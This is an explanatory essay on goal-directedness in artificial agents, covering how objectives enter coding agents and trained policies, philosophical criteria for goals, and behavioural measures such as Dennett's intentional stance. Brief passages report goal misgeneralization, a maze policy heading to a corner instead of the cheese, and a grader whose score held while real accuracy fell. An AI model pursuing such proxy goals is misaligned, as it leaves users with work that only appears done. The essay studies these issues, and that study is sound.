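# Goal-directedness in artificial agents: specified objectives, learned goals and purposes of a system's own

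## How an objective enters an artificial system

Goal-directedness is the tendency of behaviour to move towards an outcome and to adjust when circumstances change. A dog that walks round a fence to reach its food is goal-directed, and so, in a weaker sense, is a thermostat that switches the heating on after someone opens a window. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have long attributed goals to people and animals to explain what they do, and engineers now face the same task with AI systems. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that such attributions help to predict behaviour, but that researchers have no established method for making them reliably.

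The question "What is this system's goal?" has four possible answers for an artificial system, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind. The example of a coding agent illustrates all four. A coding agent is a program built around a language model (a neural network that has learned to predict text), and it can read files, edit them and run commands. Suppose a user reports that a calendar application crashes on 29 February and asks the agent to fix the bug.

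### Four answers to one question

The *intended goal* is what the designers want the system to bring about. Here they want, roughly, a calendar that works on every date, with nothing else broken, in code its maintainers would accept, though nobody writes all of this down.

What the designers do write down is the *specified objective*, and it has to be something a computer can calculate. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, describe the standard recipe for coding agents. Each training problem comes with hidden tests, which are small programs that run the repaired code and report a pass or a fail. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is gone. "Pass-to-pass" tests already pass, and they catch a repair that damages something else. Write o_t(s) = 1 if the code in state s passes test t, and 0 if it fails. The score for a problem with m tests is then

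R(s) = o_1(s) × o_2(s) × … × o_m(s),

which equals 1 only when every test passes. The same intended goal is compatible with other formulas. An obvious one is the share of tests passed, but with 97 pass-to-pass tests and 3 fail-to-pass tests an agent that changed nothing at all would score 0.97. Xu and colleagues found that training on the raw share eventually made their agent collapse. Their own method gives more weight to the tests that few attempted repairs pass, and it also credits progress made partway through an attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software-repair problems, an agent trained this way solved 38.3 per cent of the problems in a single attempt, against 34.6 per cent for the all-or-nothing score. The designers' wish was the same in both cases.

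The *instructed goal* is a task that a user or operator gives to the finished system in words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents both the opening instructions and the training score of a coding agent. The instructions describe the model as an autonomous software engineer with a reported issue to resolve, and list steps such as reproducing the bug, verifying the fix and submitting once all tests pass. The training score records only whether the repair passes the issue's regression tests. The two overlap a good deal, but the instructions are text that the model reads before it acts, while the score is a number that another program calculates afterwards. Chai and Railton (2025) describe instructed goals in *Agency in Humans and AI* when they observe that the people operating today's AI agents mostly specify the agents' goals from outside, as a passenger gives a driverless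 car its destination.

That leaves the *learned goal*, the outcome that the trained system's behaviour is organised around, regardless of what anyone specified. For the coding agent, it might be a working calendar, a row of passed tests, or something narrower, such as making the error message go away. These can coincide so often on the training problems that an observer could not tell which one the agent had learned. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes the "intended objective", the reward used in training, from the "behavioral objective", the different reward that an agent appears to optimise when it acts capably in a new environment and scores badly there. These terms do not separate what the designers want from the formula they write. That distinction is useful for a coding agent because a test suite can miss much of what a maintainer cares about.

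### Policy, reward and grader

Reinforcement learning is training that makes actions followed by high reward more likely. Lambert's *RLHF Book* (2026), a textbook on training language models, introduces it with a thermostat that has to discover its job. The thermostat observes the temperature of the room, say 65 degrees Fahrenheit, and can turn the heater on or off. Its *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Its *reward* is a number: 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70, and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. After many rounds of trial and adjustment the policy may settle on turning the heater on below 70 degrees and off otherwise. In symbols, training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

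r(s_0, a_0) + γ r(s_1, a_1) + γ² r(s_2, a_2) + …,

where s_t and a_t are the state and the action at step t, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count beside earlier ones.

The *grader* is whatever process scores the system's outputs and so sets the reward. For the thermostat, the grader can be a thermometer and a comparison of its reading with the target temperature. For a coding agent, it is usually the test suite. However, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes training in which most of the software problems had no environment for running the code, so the developers had another language model judge the quality of each repair.

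With a language model, the policy is the network itself, the state is the text so far, and an action is the next piece of text. Verma (2026) explains the update in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. The model produces several complete attempts at the same problem, and the grader scores each one. Training then makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. Xu and colleagues compare each attempt's score with the average score of the other attempts. If two attempts out of eight pass all the tests, each success counts for 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, and each failure for 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the agent learns nothing from that problem.

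The reward hypothesis, an old conjecture in reinforcement learning, holds that goals and purposes can be well thought of as the maximisation of an expected sum of rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) includes a version for the case in which a designer has a goal in mind for a separate learning agent. In this version, a reward captures the designer's goal if the designer prefers one policy to another exactly when the first collects more expected reward in the long run. This condition relates the intended goal to the specified objective and does not cover the learned goal.

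### From text prediction to an agent with tools

A language model goes through several kinds of training, each with its own specified objective. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In Verma's example, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may well produce "What is the capital of Germany?", because quiz questions tend to come in lists.

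In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to imitate those responses, which gets it to answer in the expected form. Many developers then tune the model on preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which one they would favour, and reinforcement learning trains the model to produce answers that this network scores highly. The most recent addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result, as the hidden tests do for a coding agent. The order is not fixed. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning twice. By Lambert's figures, its reinforcement learning took about 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining the underlying model.

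The "specified objective" of a finished language model is a series of objectives, and only the later ones concern performing tasks. When the grader is a program, a model cannot raise its score through flattery, but Verma warns that the program can still check the wrong thing. In one of his runs, the training score held at 0.50 while the model's real accuracy fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent.

Engineers turn the trained model into an agent by putting it inside a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's coding agent. Ordinary software, called the harness, assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the user's machine and finally the user's request. The model responds with either a message or a call to a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs any tool call, adds the output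 to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times for a single request. The loop stops when the model produces a message to the user instead of another tool call. The basic loop has no separate check that, for example, a bug has been fixed, so the model's output determines when the job counts as finished.

### Where an objective can sit

An ordinary thermostat stores a target temperature and compares the room with it, so turning the dial changes the device's behaviour at once. A classical chess engine does something similar with far more computation. Stockfish 17, which *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) ranks as the strongest engine of its time, searches through sequences of moves and replies and scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function. It then plays the move that leads to the best score it can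 secure against good replies. The objective is part of the running program, which uses it for every choice.

In Lambert's learning thermostat, by contrast, the objective is part of the training process, and the trained policy does not use it. Once training has ended, an engineer could delete the reward calculation and the heater would switch on and off exactly as before. The learned rule still contains the number 70, but only because training put it there, and a new reward would have no effect without more training.

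Chess has examples of this as well. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a network trained to approximate the chess engine Stockfish 16. It reached grandmaster level against human opponents on an online chess site without searching. The networks of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that trains by self-play, are even stronger without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a position in which White can give checkmate in one move. Any program that looked one move ahead and tested for mate would find it. Leela's network gave the mating move a probability of 28.8 per cent, less than the 35.8 per cent it gave a pawn capture. Engineers can also place such a network inside a search, as the AlphaZero engine did, and the running program then compares outcomes again. Where the objective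 sits therefore depends on the whole system, not just the network.

Two essays by AI alignment researchers, *Models don't get reward* and *Reward is not the optimization target*, point out that the training procedure uses reward to select a network's parameters, and the network itself does not receive it. (Designers can feed past rewards in as an input, but usually don't.) *Reward is not the optimization target* also draws a stronger, disputed conclusion that networks trained by policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from scored attempts, will not in general come to pursue reward. It contrasts these methods with value iteration, an older algorithm that keeps a table of how good each state is, spreads reward through the table from state to neighbouring state, and acts on the result. A network that does not receive reward may still compute how good a situation is. For example,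 Lin and colleagues found features inside Leela's network that become active when it rates a position as very good.

An objective can also be given as a sentence that the system reads at run time, such as the user's request to the coding agent. A much simpler example is *BabyAI* (2018), a platform where an agent moves around a grid of coloured objects. At every step, the agent receives a written instruction and a view of the squares in front of it. Changing the instruction can change the behaviour without new training or code. This works only because earlier training produced a policy that responds to instructions. A base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, might answer a request to fix a bug with a list of further requests.

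### The mouse and the cheese

A small grid makes the differences easier to see. Each square is empty, contains a wall, or contains the cheese. A mouse-like agent moves up, down, left or right, one square at a time, and stays where it is if it runs into a wall. The intended goal is for the mouse to reach the cheese. Engineers could build the mouse in three ways.

The *searching mouse* runs A\*, a standard route-finding algorithm. For each partial route, the program adds the steps already taken to an estimate of the steps remaining. The estimate is the number of rows plus the number of columns from the route's end to the cheese, ignoring walls. The program keeps extending the route with the lowest total until a route reaches the cheese. If the cheese is three rows and two columns away, the first estimate is five, but walls may make the actual route seven or nine steps long. This mouse chooses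 each move using a map, the coordinates of the cheese and the running totals. Arghal and colleagues used the same algorithm to work out the best moves in their own grids.

The policy of the *trained mouse* is a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for reaching cheese. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a real example with 3.5 million parameters. With its weights fixed, the network takes the current picture of the maze as input and outputs a probability for each move. No programmer gave it a variable for the cheese's coordinates, and the reward is not one of its inputs. During training, the cheese was always in the top right-hand part of the maze. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse went to the cheese in some mazes and to the top right-hand corner in others.

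The *instructed mouse* is a language model that receives the grid as text, along with a sentence telling it to reach the cheese. Arghal and colleagues built theirs from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, and used a plain goal square in place of the cheese. The model reasons in writing and then names one move. Its choice depends on the written map, the sentence and whatever its weights contribute, so nobody had to write a reward for cheese.

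To send the searching mouse to a different square, a programmer edits the coordinates. The trained mouse ordinarily needs more training with a different reward, and the instructed mouse needs a new instruction. On an easy grid, an observer might see all three take the same path.

*Engineered purposiveness* is the goal-directedness a system has because people specified an objective and built or trained the system accordingly. In the searching mouse, it comes from a target and an algorithm. In the coding agent, it comes from many layers combined: text to predict, demonstrations to imitate, preferences and tests to score well on, a loop that keeps the model working, and a user who wants the calendar to open on 29 February. The term covers whatever goal-directedness these layers produce together, including a learned goal that no designer had in mind. It leaves open whether such a system could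 also have a purpose of its own.

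## What makes behaviour goal-directed

An observer who sees the searching mouse, the trained mouse and the instructed mouse all end up at the cheese can't tell from that alone whether any of them was trying to get there. A marble dropped into a bowl also ends up in the same place every time, and few people would say it has a goal. Engineers, philosophers and psychologists have looked for a criterion that separates these cases. The early proposals relied on behaviour alone, and their failures show how much the criterion has to depend on what happens inside the system.

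### Behaviour corrected by its own error

The best-known modern definition of purposeful behaviour grew out of military research in the Second World War. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. They later wrote a short general account of purpose with Arturo Rosenblueth of Harvard Medical School. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) ignores what an object is made of and considers only its output and how that output depends on its input. The paper defines behaviour as purposeful if one can interpret that behaviour as directed towards a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event.

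Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that their definition of purposeful behaviour is vague, and they narrow it with examples. A clock runs in an orderly way, but its hands do not move towards a final condition. A person can use a gun for a purpose but can also fire it at random, and a roulette wheel is designed to behave without purpose. A torpedo that steers towards its target is different, because seeking the target is part of how it works. Rosenblueth and colleagues call such machines "intrinsically purposeful", which leaves open whether the torpedo's purpose originates in the torpedo. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, objects that a goal must belong to an agent, and that feedback does not supply one.

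Feedback is the more precise part of the definition. A system has negative feedback when its current distance from the goal controls what it does next so as to reduce that distance. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that uses this kind of feedback. They count a frog's strike at a fly as purposeful but not teleological, because the strike is over before a signal from the eye could correct it.

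A little algebra shows how feedback can succeed or fail. Let g be the goal, x_t the system's position at step t, and e_t = g − x_t its error. If the system moves by k times its error at each step, then

e_(t+1) = (1 − k) e_t.

With k = 0.5, an error of 8 shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. With k = 2.5, the same error becomes −12, then 18, then −27, so the system overshoots by more each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that misses its target in this way, and compare it with patients who have a disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

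This account also removed an old worry about purposes, that explaining behaviour by a goal seems to make a future event cause a present one. In a feedback system, the present error causes the behaviour, and the torpedo obeys ordinary physics throughout its course to the ship.

### Persistence and plasticity

In the following decades, several philosophers of biology looked for marks of goal-directedness that an observer could check without knowing the mechanism. *Teleology* (Tugby, 2024) discusses two of these marks in the work of Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Nagel. Behaviour is *persistent* towards an outcome if the system makes up for disturbances that would otherwise prevent it. Behaviour is *plastic* if the system can reach the outcome from different starting points or by different routes. A falcon hunting over a field shows both, since it can start from anywhere above the field and changes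 course when its prey does.

Nagel's version is the most exact. In it, the states of a system S's parts at a given moment make up its overall state, and G is the goal state. A "primary variation" is a change in one part that would take S out of G if the other parts stayed as they were. S is "directively organised" towards G if, for some range of primary variations, the other parts change so that S stays in G or moves back towards it.

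Suppose a room at 20 degrees loses 1 kilowatt of heat and its heater supplies 1 kilowatt on average. Someone opens a window and the loss rises to 2 kilowatts. The room would cool if the heater ran as before, but the thermostat keeps the heater on for longer, until the average supply is also 2 kilowatts. If the heater can deliver at most 3 kilowatts, the system can compensate for losses only up to that amount. Nagel treated the width of this range as the degree to which a system is directively organised.

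A homing missile passes both tests, since it turns when its target turns and a crew can launch it from many directions. According to Suppes's *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel used the knee-jerk reflex as an example of a process that is controlled by a built-in biological programme but is not goal-directed, because it lacks persistence. If somebody holds the leg down, the reflex does not produce the kick in another way.

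### The marble in the bowl

The marble also passes this test, because it rolls back to the bottom of the bowl after a push and gets there from any starting point inside. A pendulum in gusts of wind behaves similarly. The feedback equation doesn't exclude the marble either, because near the bottom of the bowl the force on the marble is roughly proportional to its distance from the lowest point and pushes it back toward that point.

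Nagel replied that the variables controlling a goal-directed system must be independent of one another, so that any value of one is compatible, within limits, with any value of the others at the same moment. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and reduce the flow of steam. Until an engineer connects the governor to the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. In the bowl, the laws of motion already tie the restoring force on the marble to its displacement, so the two are not independent.

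In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tries several readings of this condition and finds a counterexample to each. If two independent variables are enough, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, because temperature changes the band's length and gravity does not determine the temperature. If the system needs two independent *restoring* forces, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it qualifies. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes the magnet, but it also excludes a textbook case of goal-directedness, in which the kidneys and muscles together keep the water content of a mammal's blood at about 90 per cent. They are excluded because they respond to the blood and not to each other.

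Nagel's later version required the balance between disturbance and correction to come from how the system is put together. Bedau answers that the marble in the bowl also depends on structure, since breaking the bowl destroys the balance. This example seems less decisive than his others. A disconnected governor has arms that can still spread, and it can be reconnected, whereas a broken bowl leaves no separate correcting part to reconnect. Even so, Nagel's condition now concerns how the system is built, so an observer could not apply it by watching behaviour alone.

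Bedau thinks the missing condition is value. The marble's return to the bottom of the bowl benefits nobody. If an animal had a marble and bowl as its organ of balance, the same motion would benefit the animal and would belong to a goal-directed system. This account handles the examples well, but it requires us to know what is good for something before we can say what its goal is. It also makes a steam engine's goal-directedness depend on the people the engine serves.

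A simpler response is to count the marble as goal-directed. *Teleology* suggests that anyone who accepts degrees of persistence and plasticity could call it slightly goal-directed and the missile much more so. Nagel resisted this because nearly every process that settles into equilibrium would then count, and the term would no longer distinguish anything. This objection is serious if goal-directedness is a yes-or-no label, but weaker if it is a matter of degree, because processes that all count as goal-directed can still differ in how goal-directed they are.

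### Goals that never come about

Suppose a chemist spends years looking for an element that does not exist, trying one ore after another, repeating failed experiments and buying better instruments. The chemist's behaviour is clearly goal-directed, but it cannot be plastic in the sense defined above, because no route leads to the element. An account based on feedback also excludes this case if it requires signals from the goal, since a nonexistent element cannot produce any. A missile that chases a decoy and a thermostat with a broken heater raise a milder version of the problem, since each fails to reach its goal but others of the same design may have reached theirs.

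If a system can count as goal-directed without ever succeeding, its behaviour fits too many goals. The philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Its crouching is compatible with waiting for a mouse or for a bird. Nagel's independence condition, which he introduced to deal with marbles and pendulums, does not solve this problem, because it restricts how the parts of a system are connected and does not single out one outcome as the goal.

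The definition cannot be repaired simply by asking what the cat *would* do. The cat would chase a mouse if one appeared, but, as Scheffler pointed out, it would also go for a bowl of cream, and it was not waiting for cream. The test can also miss a goal that the cat does have. In *The property of goal-directedness* (2024), Tugby imagines that the owner would offer the cat some salmon at the moment the mouse appeared. The cat would then ignore the mouse, although it had been waiting for one. Adding "as long as the cat's goal does not change" uses the notion that the definition was supposed to explain. "As long as nothing gets in the way" is hardly better, because the only general description of an obstacle is something that stops the cat reaching its goal.

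These objections weaken the definition much more than the experiment. Someone who wants to know what the cat is waiting for can still test this by releasing a mouse one day and putting out cream on another. *Teleology* accepts that such facts can be evidence of goal-directedness but denies that goal-directedness consists in them.

Other philosophers proposed that a goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal. On this view, the thermostat's dial setting fixes its target even when the heater is broken, and the chemist's idea of the element fixes what the chemist is looking for. Tugby doubts that a thermostat literally represents anything. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, is more optimistic about the general approach. He points out that a representation need not be conscious, and that cognitive science already attributes unconscious representations to organisms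 and their parts.

The searching mouse illustrates the proposal. If someone removes the cheese but leaves the stored coordinates unchanged, the mouse walks to an empty square, and a programmer can read the coordinates to see what it was looking for. Nobody wrote such coordinates into the trained mouse, and its successful training runs were as ambiguous as the cat's crouch, because they fitted both "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right".

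### Direction from a larger structure

Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock's field theory keeps persistence and plasticity as the marks of goal-directedness but explains them by something outside the goal-directed entity. In *Agency as Internal Control*, they argue that the entity sits inside a larger "field" that guides it. Their main example is a dung beetle leaving a dung pile with its ball. The beetle has to get away from rivals without circling back, and it uses the polarised light of the sky to hold its course over stones and through grass. When experimenters fitted beetles with shields that blocked their view upwards, the beetles could not find their way from the pile.

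The beetle needs eyes, a brain and legs, but none of these contains information about the way out of this particular pile. Babcock and McShea also argue that one knock could ruin a route stored in the beetle's head, whereas the sky is still there after a stumble. They describe cells in an embryo in the same way. Chemical gradients much larger than any single cell direct the cells and bring back those that stray.

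On this view a rock falling down a well is goal-directed, though only minimally, with gravity as its field, and the marble in the bowl presumably is too. The rock lacks *agency*, which Babcock and McShea define as control of the system by fields that lie within it. They illustrate the difference with two swimmers moving away from a beach. A current drags one out to sea, while the other swims out to escape some noisy children. Both movements are goal-directed, but only the second is agential, because the field guiding it includes a large pattern of brain activity that corresponds to wanting quiet.

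Babcock and McShea's account has the odd consequence that a bacterium following a trail of food has less agency than one wandering where there is no trail, because the trail partly controls the bacterium that follows it. They accept this and add that a bacterium with full agency starves, since it has no trail to lead it to food.

The theory is persuasive about navigation. All three mice need a map, a picture or a written grid to find the cheese, and without it they would be as lost as a shielded beetle. But the same picture could guide a mouse that seeks cheese or one that avoids it, so the difference is in the mice. Babcock and McShea say that knowing the field is not enough to tell whether an entity will be goal-directed in it. The chemist's search is even harder to explain, because a nonexistent element has no field. Babcock and McShea could treat the chemist's wants as fields inside the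 brain, as they do for the second swimmer. But "field" would then cover both the light of the sky and a desire, and the explanation would have moved inside the system.

### Three ways in which biologists speak of goals

Part of the disagreement comes from people using "goal" for different things. Okasha separates three settings in which biologists attribute goals. The first is the debate that Nagel took part in, about everything in the living world that reliably reaches an endpoint, including the growth of an embryo, the control of body temperature and the migration of birds. The second is the study of animal minds, where goal-directed behaviour means behaviour that comes from a mental representation of the goal. The third is evolutionary biology, where researchers often treat an organism as if it were an agent trying to survive and reproduce. They may say, for example, that a female rat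 kills her malformed offspring because she knows they will not live and does not want to waste resources on them.

An insect flying towards a lamp has a goal by Nagel's standards, but researchers who study animal minds use it as an example of behaviour without one. Claims about AI agents are ambiguous in the same way. "The agent's goal is to pass the tests" could mean that the agent tends to pass them despite obstacles, or that something inside it represents passing them and guides its choices.

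Okasha doubts that Nagel's broad category picks out a single kind of thing. Knowing how a tadpole becomes a frog doesn't help a biologist explain how a salmon finds the stream where it hatched. People also tend to see purposes where there are none, and the processes on Nagel's list may have nothing in common except that they seem purposeful to people. Okasha thinks that goal-directedness is an objective feature of the world only if these processes share some internal mechanism, and that the best candidate is a representation of the endpoint.

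Impressive behaviour is weak evidence that an agent represents a goal. Okasha cites *Portia* spiders, which make long detours around obstacles to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way. Experiments showed that the spider chooses its direction at each moment by whether it sees horizontal lines, though it seems to study the terrain and plan a route beforehand. Its behaviour is persistent and plastic enough to count as goal-directed on Nagel's account, but it involves no planning.

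### After the reward loses its value

Okasha describes a stricter test proposed by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. Under this test, an action is goal-directed only if it is sensitive both to whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal (the *goal criterion*) and to the causal link between the action and the outcome (the *instrumental criterion*).

Experimenters test the goal criterion by devaluing a reward. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter gives the rat an aversion to that food, for instance by making the rat ill after it eats some. The rat then returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing, so that it can't learn from experience that pressing brings a food it dislikes. A comparison group that became ill after eating a different food shows whether illness alone makes rats press less.

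If the rat still presses as much after the food has become bad, Dickinson classes the pressing as a habit. If it presses less, it has combined two facts it learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad. To test the instrumental criterion, the experimenter moves the reward from one action to another and observes whether the animal can learn the change. Dickinson argues that rats meet both criteria.

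Okasha finds the instrumental criterion too demanding, since an animal might act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn new causal connections. The goal criterion is harder to dismiss. The lever, the cage and the reward history are the same before and after the food is devalued, so a change in pressing must come from a change in how the animal values the food. Persistence and plasticity are not enough to show this, because habits can also be robust and flexible.

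### The test on the grid

The three mice give different results on these tests because they work differently. They differ least in how they handle ordinary disturbances. The searching mouse recovers from being moved one square to the side, provided it plans again at every step. A version that planned once and then followed a fixed list of moves would behave like the frog's strike and could end up against a wall. The trained mouse can often recover without planning, because it looks at the current picture before each move. The instructed mouse can too, if it reads the updated grid correctly.

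If the cheese went bad but looked the same, the trained mouse would still walk to it as before. Its weights are fixed and it has no memory of earlier meals, so the same picture of the maze produces the same move probabilities. By Dickinson's goal criterion its behaviour is a habit, however many mazes it can solve. Further training could change this, but then the researchers would be testing a different policy.

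The searching mouse also fails the test if its program contains only a map and a target square, because a bad meal changes neither. A programmer could add a table giving the value of each object and a rule that lowers the value of anything that makes the mouse ill. After one bad meal of cheese outside the maze, the program's next plan would then no longer lead to the cheese, and the mouse would stay away without having practised any new moves. A planner therefore passes the test only if it also stores the value of the outcome where experience can change it.

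With the instructed mouse, the model can respond to the bad cheese only if the prompt mentions it. If the prompt describes the cheese as poisonous but still orders the mouse to reach it, the model may obey the order or act on the warning, and only a trial would show which. If it turns away, it has responded to information about the outcome without any change in its weights, which the trained mouse cannot do. Still, the model may have learned in training to avoid anything described as poisonous, much as the *Portia* spider responds to horizontal lines. An experimenter could make that explanation less likely by devaluing the cheese in unfamiliar ways, for example by stating that the mouse has just eaten its fill.

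The instrumental criterion gives different results. If the controls are reversed, so that "up" moves the mouse down, the improved searching mouse fails, although it passed the devaluation test. Its program is still written for the original controls, so it plans a correct route on its map but walks the wrong way. The trained mouse fails for the same reason as before. The instructed mouse may do best, provided its prompt includes a record of past moves and their results from which it can work out the reversal.

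### Degrees and internal requirements

Persistence and plasticity come in degrees. We can count the starting squares from which a mouse reaches the cheese, or the added walls it can cope with. These counts may disagree, and a mouse that recovers from every push may fail to find the cheese in an unfamiliar maze, so there may be no single scale for ranking all systems. Agency in Babcock and McShea's sense also comes in degrees, because it increases with the number and depth of the guiding structures inside the system.

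The other criteria require a particular internal structure. Negative feedback requires a path by which the error affects the next action. Nagel's independence condition requires parts that could vary separately if they were not connected, and a represented goal requires an internal state that stands for the outcome even when the outcome never occurs. Passing the devaluation test is evidence that the system can revise the value of an outcome without relearning the actions that lead to it. A rat's lever pressing can fall by different amounts after devaluation, but for it to fall at all, there must be some separation between the outcome's value and the learned actions.

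The philosopher Daniel Dennett denies that there is a firm boundary between having a goal and behaving as if one had it. Okasha thinks he may well be right, and adds that a distinction can have borderline cases and still have clear cases on either side. The marble and the chemist are clear cases, but the trained mouse is less clear. More practice could help it find the cheese in a wider range of mazes, but as long as its weights are fixed and it has no memory, one bad meal will never make it avoid the cheese.

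## Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

In Dennett's view, something is an agent with goals if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as one. Most attempts to measure goal-directedness build on this idea. It suits neural networks well because an observer can test a guess about a system's goal against its behaviour without first finding the goal among millions of weights.

### The intentional stance

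Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes several ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what we know of the thing's physical make-up, as a cook does to predict what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. In the *design stance*, we assume the thing will work as its designer intended. For example, anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its dial, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

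When we take the *intentional stance*, we treat a system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and then what it ought to desire, given its place in the world and its purpose. We then predict that it will act to further its goals based on its beliefs. Dennett calls anything whose behaviour we can predict "reliably and voluminously" in this way an intentional system, and he holds that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being such a system.

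Dennett considers the objection that everything would count as an intentional system. The lectern in his lecture room, for example, could be described as a rational agent that keeps still because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. He replies that this description gives us no new predictive power, since we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. For people, animals and chess computers, by contrast, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict their behaviour.

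This reply seems to make goals depend on the limits of whoever is predicting. Dennett, borrowing an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle. They can predict a stockbroker's exact finger movements as he phones in an order for 500 shares, so they do not need the intentional stance. Dennett argues that they would still miss a pattern if they did not notice that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. That pattern exists whether or not anyone looks for it. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is, in Dennett's words, "perfectly objective".

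### Any behaviour maximises something

AI researchers often write a goal as a *utility function*, which assigns higher numbers to the outcomes an agent supposedly prefers. The AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah has argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function, which is a more general form of the lectern problem. One such function assigns 1 to the complete history of what the system actually did and 0 to every other history. A mouse that walks in circles maximises a function of this kind as perfectly as a mouse that goes straight to the cheese.

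*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises Shah's argument as having two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. The comment accepts the argument as technically sound but says it misses a connection between consistent preferences and goals.

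Shah was responding to "coherence arguments", which show that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose out by its own standards. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and who will pay a little for each swap, can keep paying forever to cycle through the same three drinks. Some people concluded that a very capable AI system would avoid such losses and would therefore pursue goals. Shah's construction shows that pursuing goals doesn't follow from avoiding losses, because the drinker may prefer the history in which all those swaps take place. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence does push systems towards goal-directedness, meaning that they consistently make certain favoured outcomes more likely. Even if Grace is right about what advanced systems will tend to become, researchers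 still need a way to check whether a particular system is goal-directed, and "it maximises some utility function" can't be the test.

A useful measure of goal-directedness has to exclude utility functions that merely copy the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Researchers have tried giving less weight to complicated functions and preventing functions from referring to the system's own actions.

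### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn Dennett's stances into a calculation that compares two kinds of description of the same behaviour and penalises complexity. A *device* description is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An *agent* description consists of a utility function and the actions that would best serve it, with some allowance for mistakes.

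Let M_agent be the probability of the observed actions, averaged over all the agent descriptions, and let M_device be the same average over all the device descriptions. If both kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

These are weighted averages. In the general version of the method, a description that takes ℓ bits to write down gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves its weight. Suppose a mouse takes 100 steps, each in one of four directions. Each step takes 2 bits to record, so Shah's utility function, which rewards exactly this path, needs about 200 bits and gets a weight of around 2^−200. A device that lists the same moves needs about as many bits, so the copied utility function gives the agent description no advantage. The agent description can easily do better with a short goal such as "reach the cheese" if that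 goal predicts most of the steps.

Orseau and colleagues apply the idea informally to some of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws predict a stone's motion better than a wish to reach the ground does, because the wish does not explain why a thrown stone follows a curve. The thermostat is a borderline case, because its mechanism ("heat when the room is too cold") and its goal ("keep the room near the set temperature") are about equally simple to describe. AlphaGo's policy network, which can play the board game Go at a high level without search, counts as an agent because its goal of winning takes a few words to state, while a mechanical description would be a huge list of weights. By the same reasoning, the trained mouse would probably count as an agent in mazes where it goes to the cheese, even though it fails Dickinson's devaluation test.

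Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a grid containing four coloured balloons. They used a small set of descriptions, in which the triangle was either an agent with one of four equally weighted goals, one for each balloon, or a device that reacted to the square ahead and to its own last move. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, the odds were still about 98,000 to 1 in favour of an agent, because simple reactions explained even this route badly. The odds clearly favoured a device when the triangle ran in circles and when it turned each time it met a wall. The wall result is less informative than it looks, because "avoid walls" was not one of the four goals.

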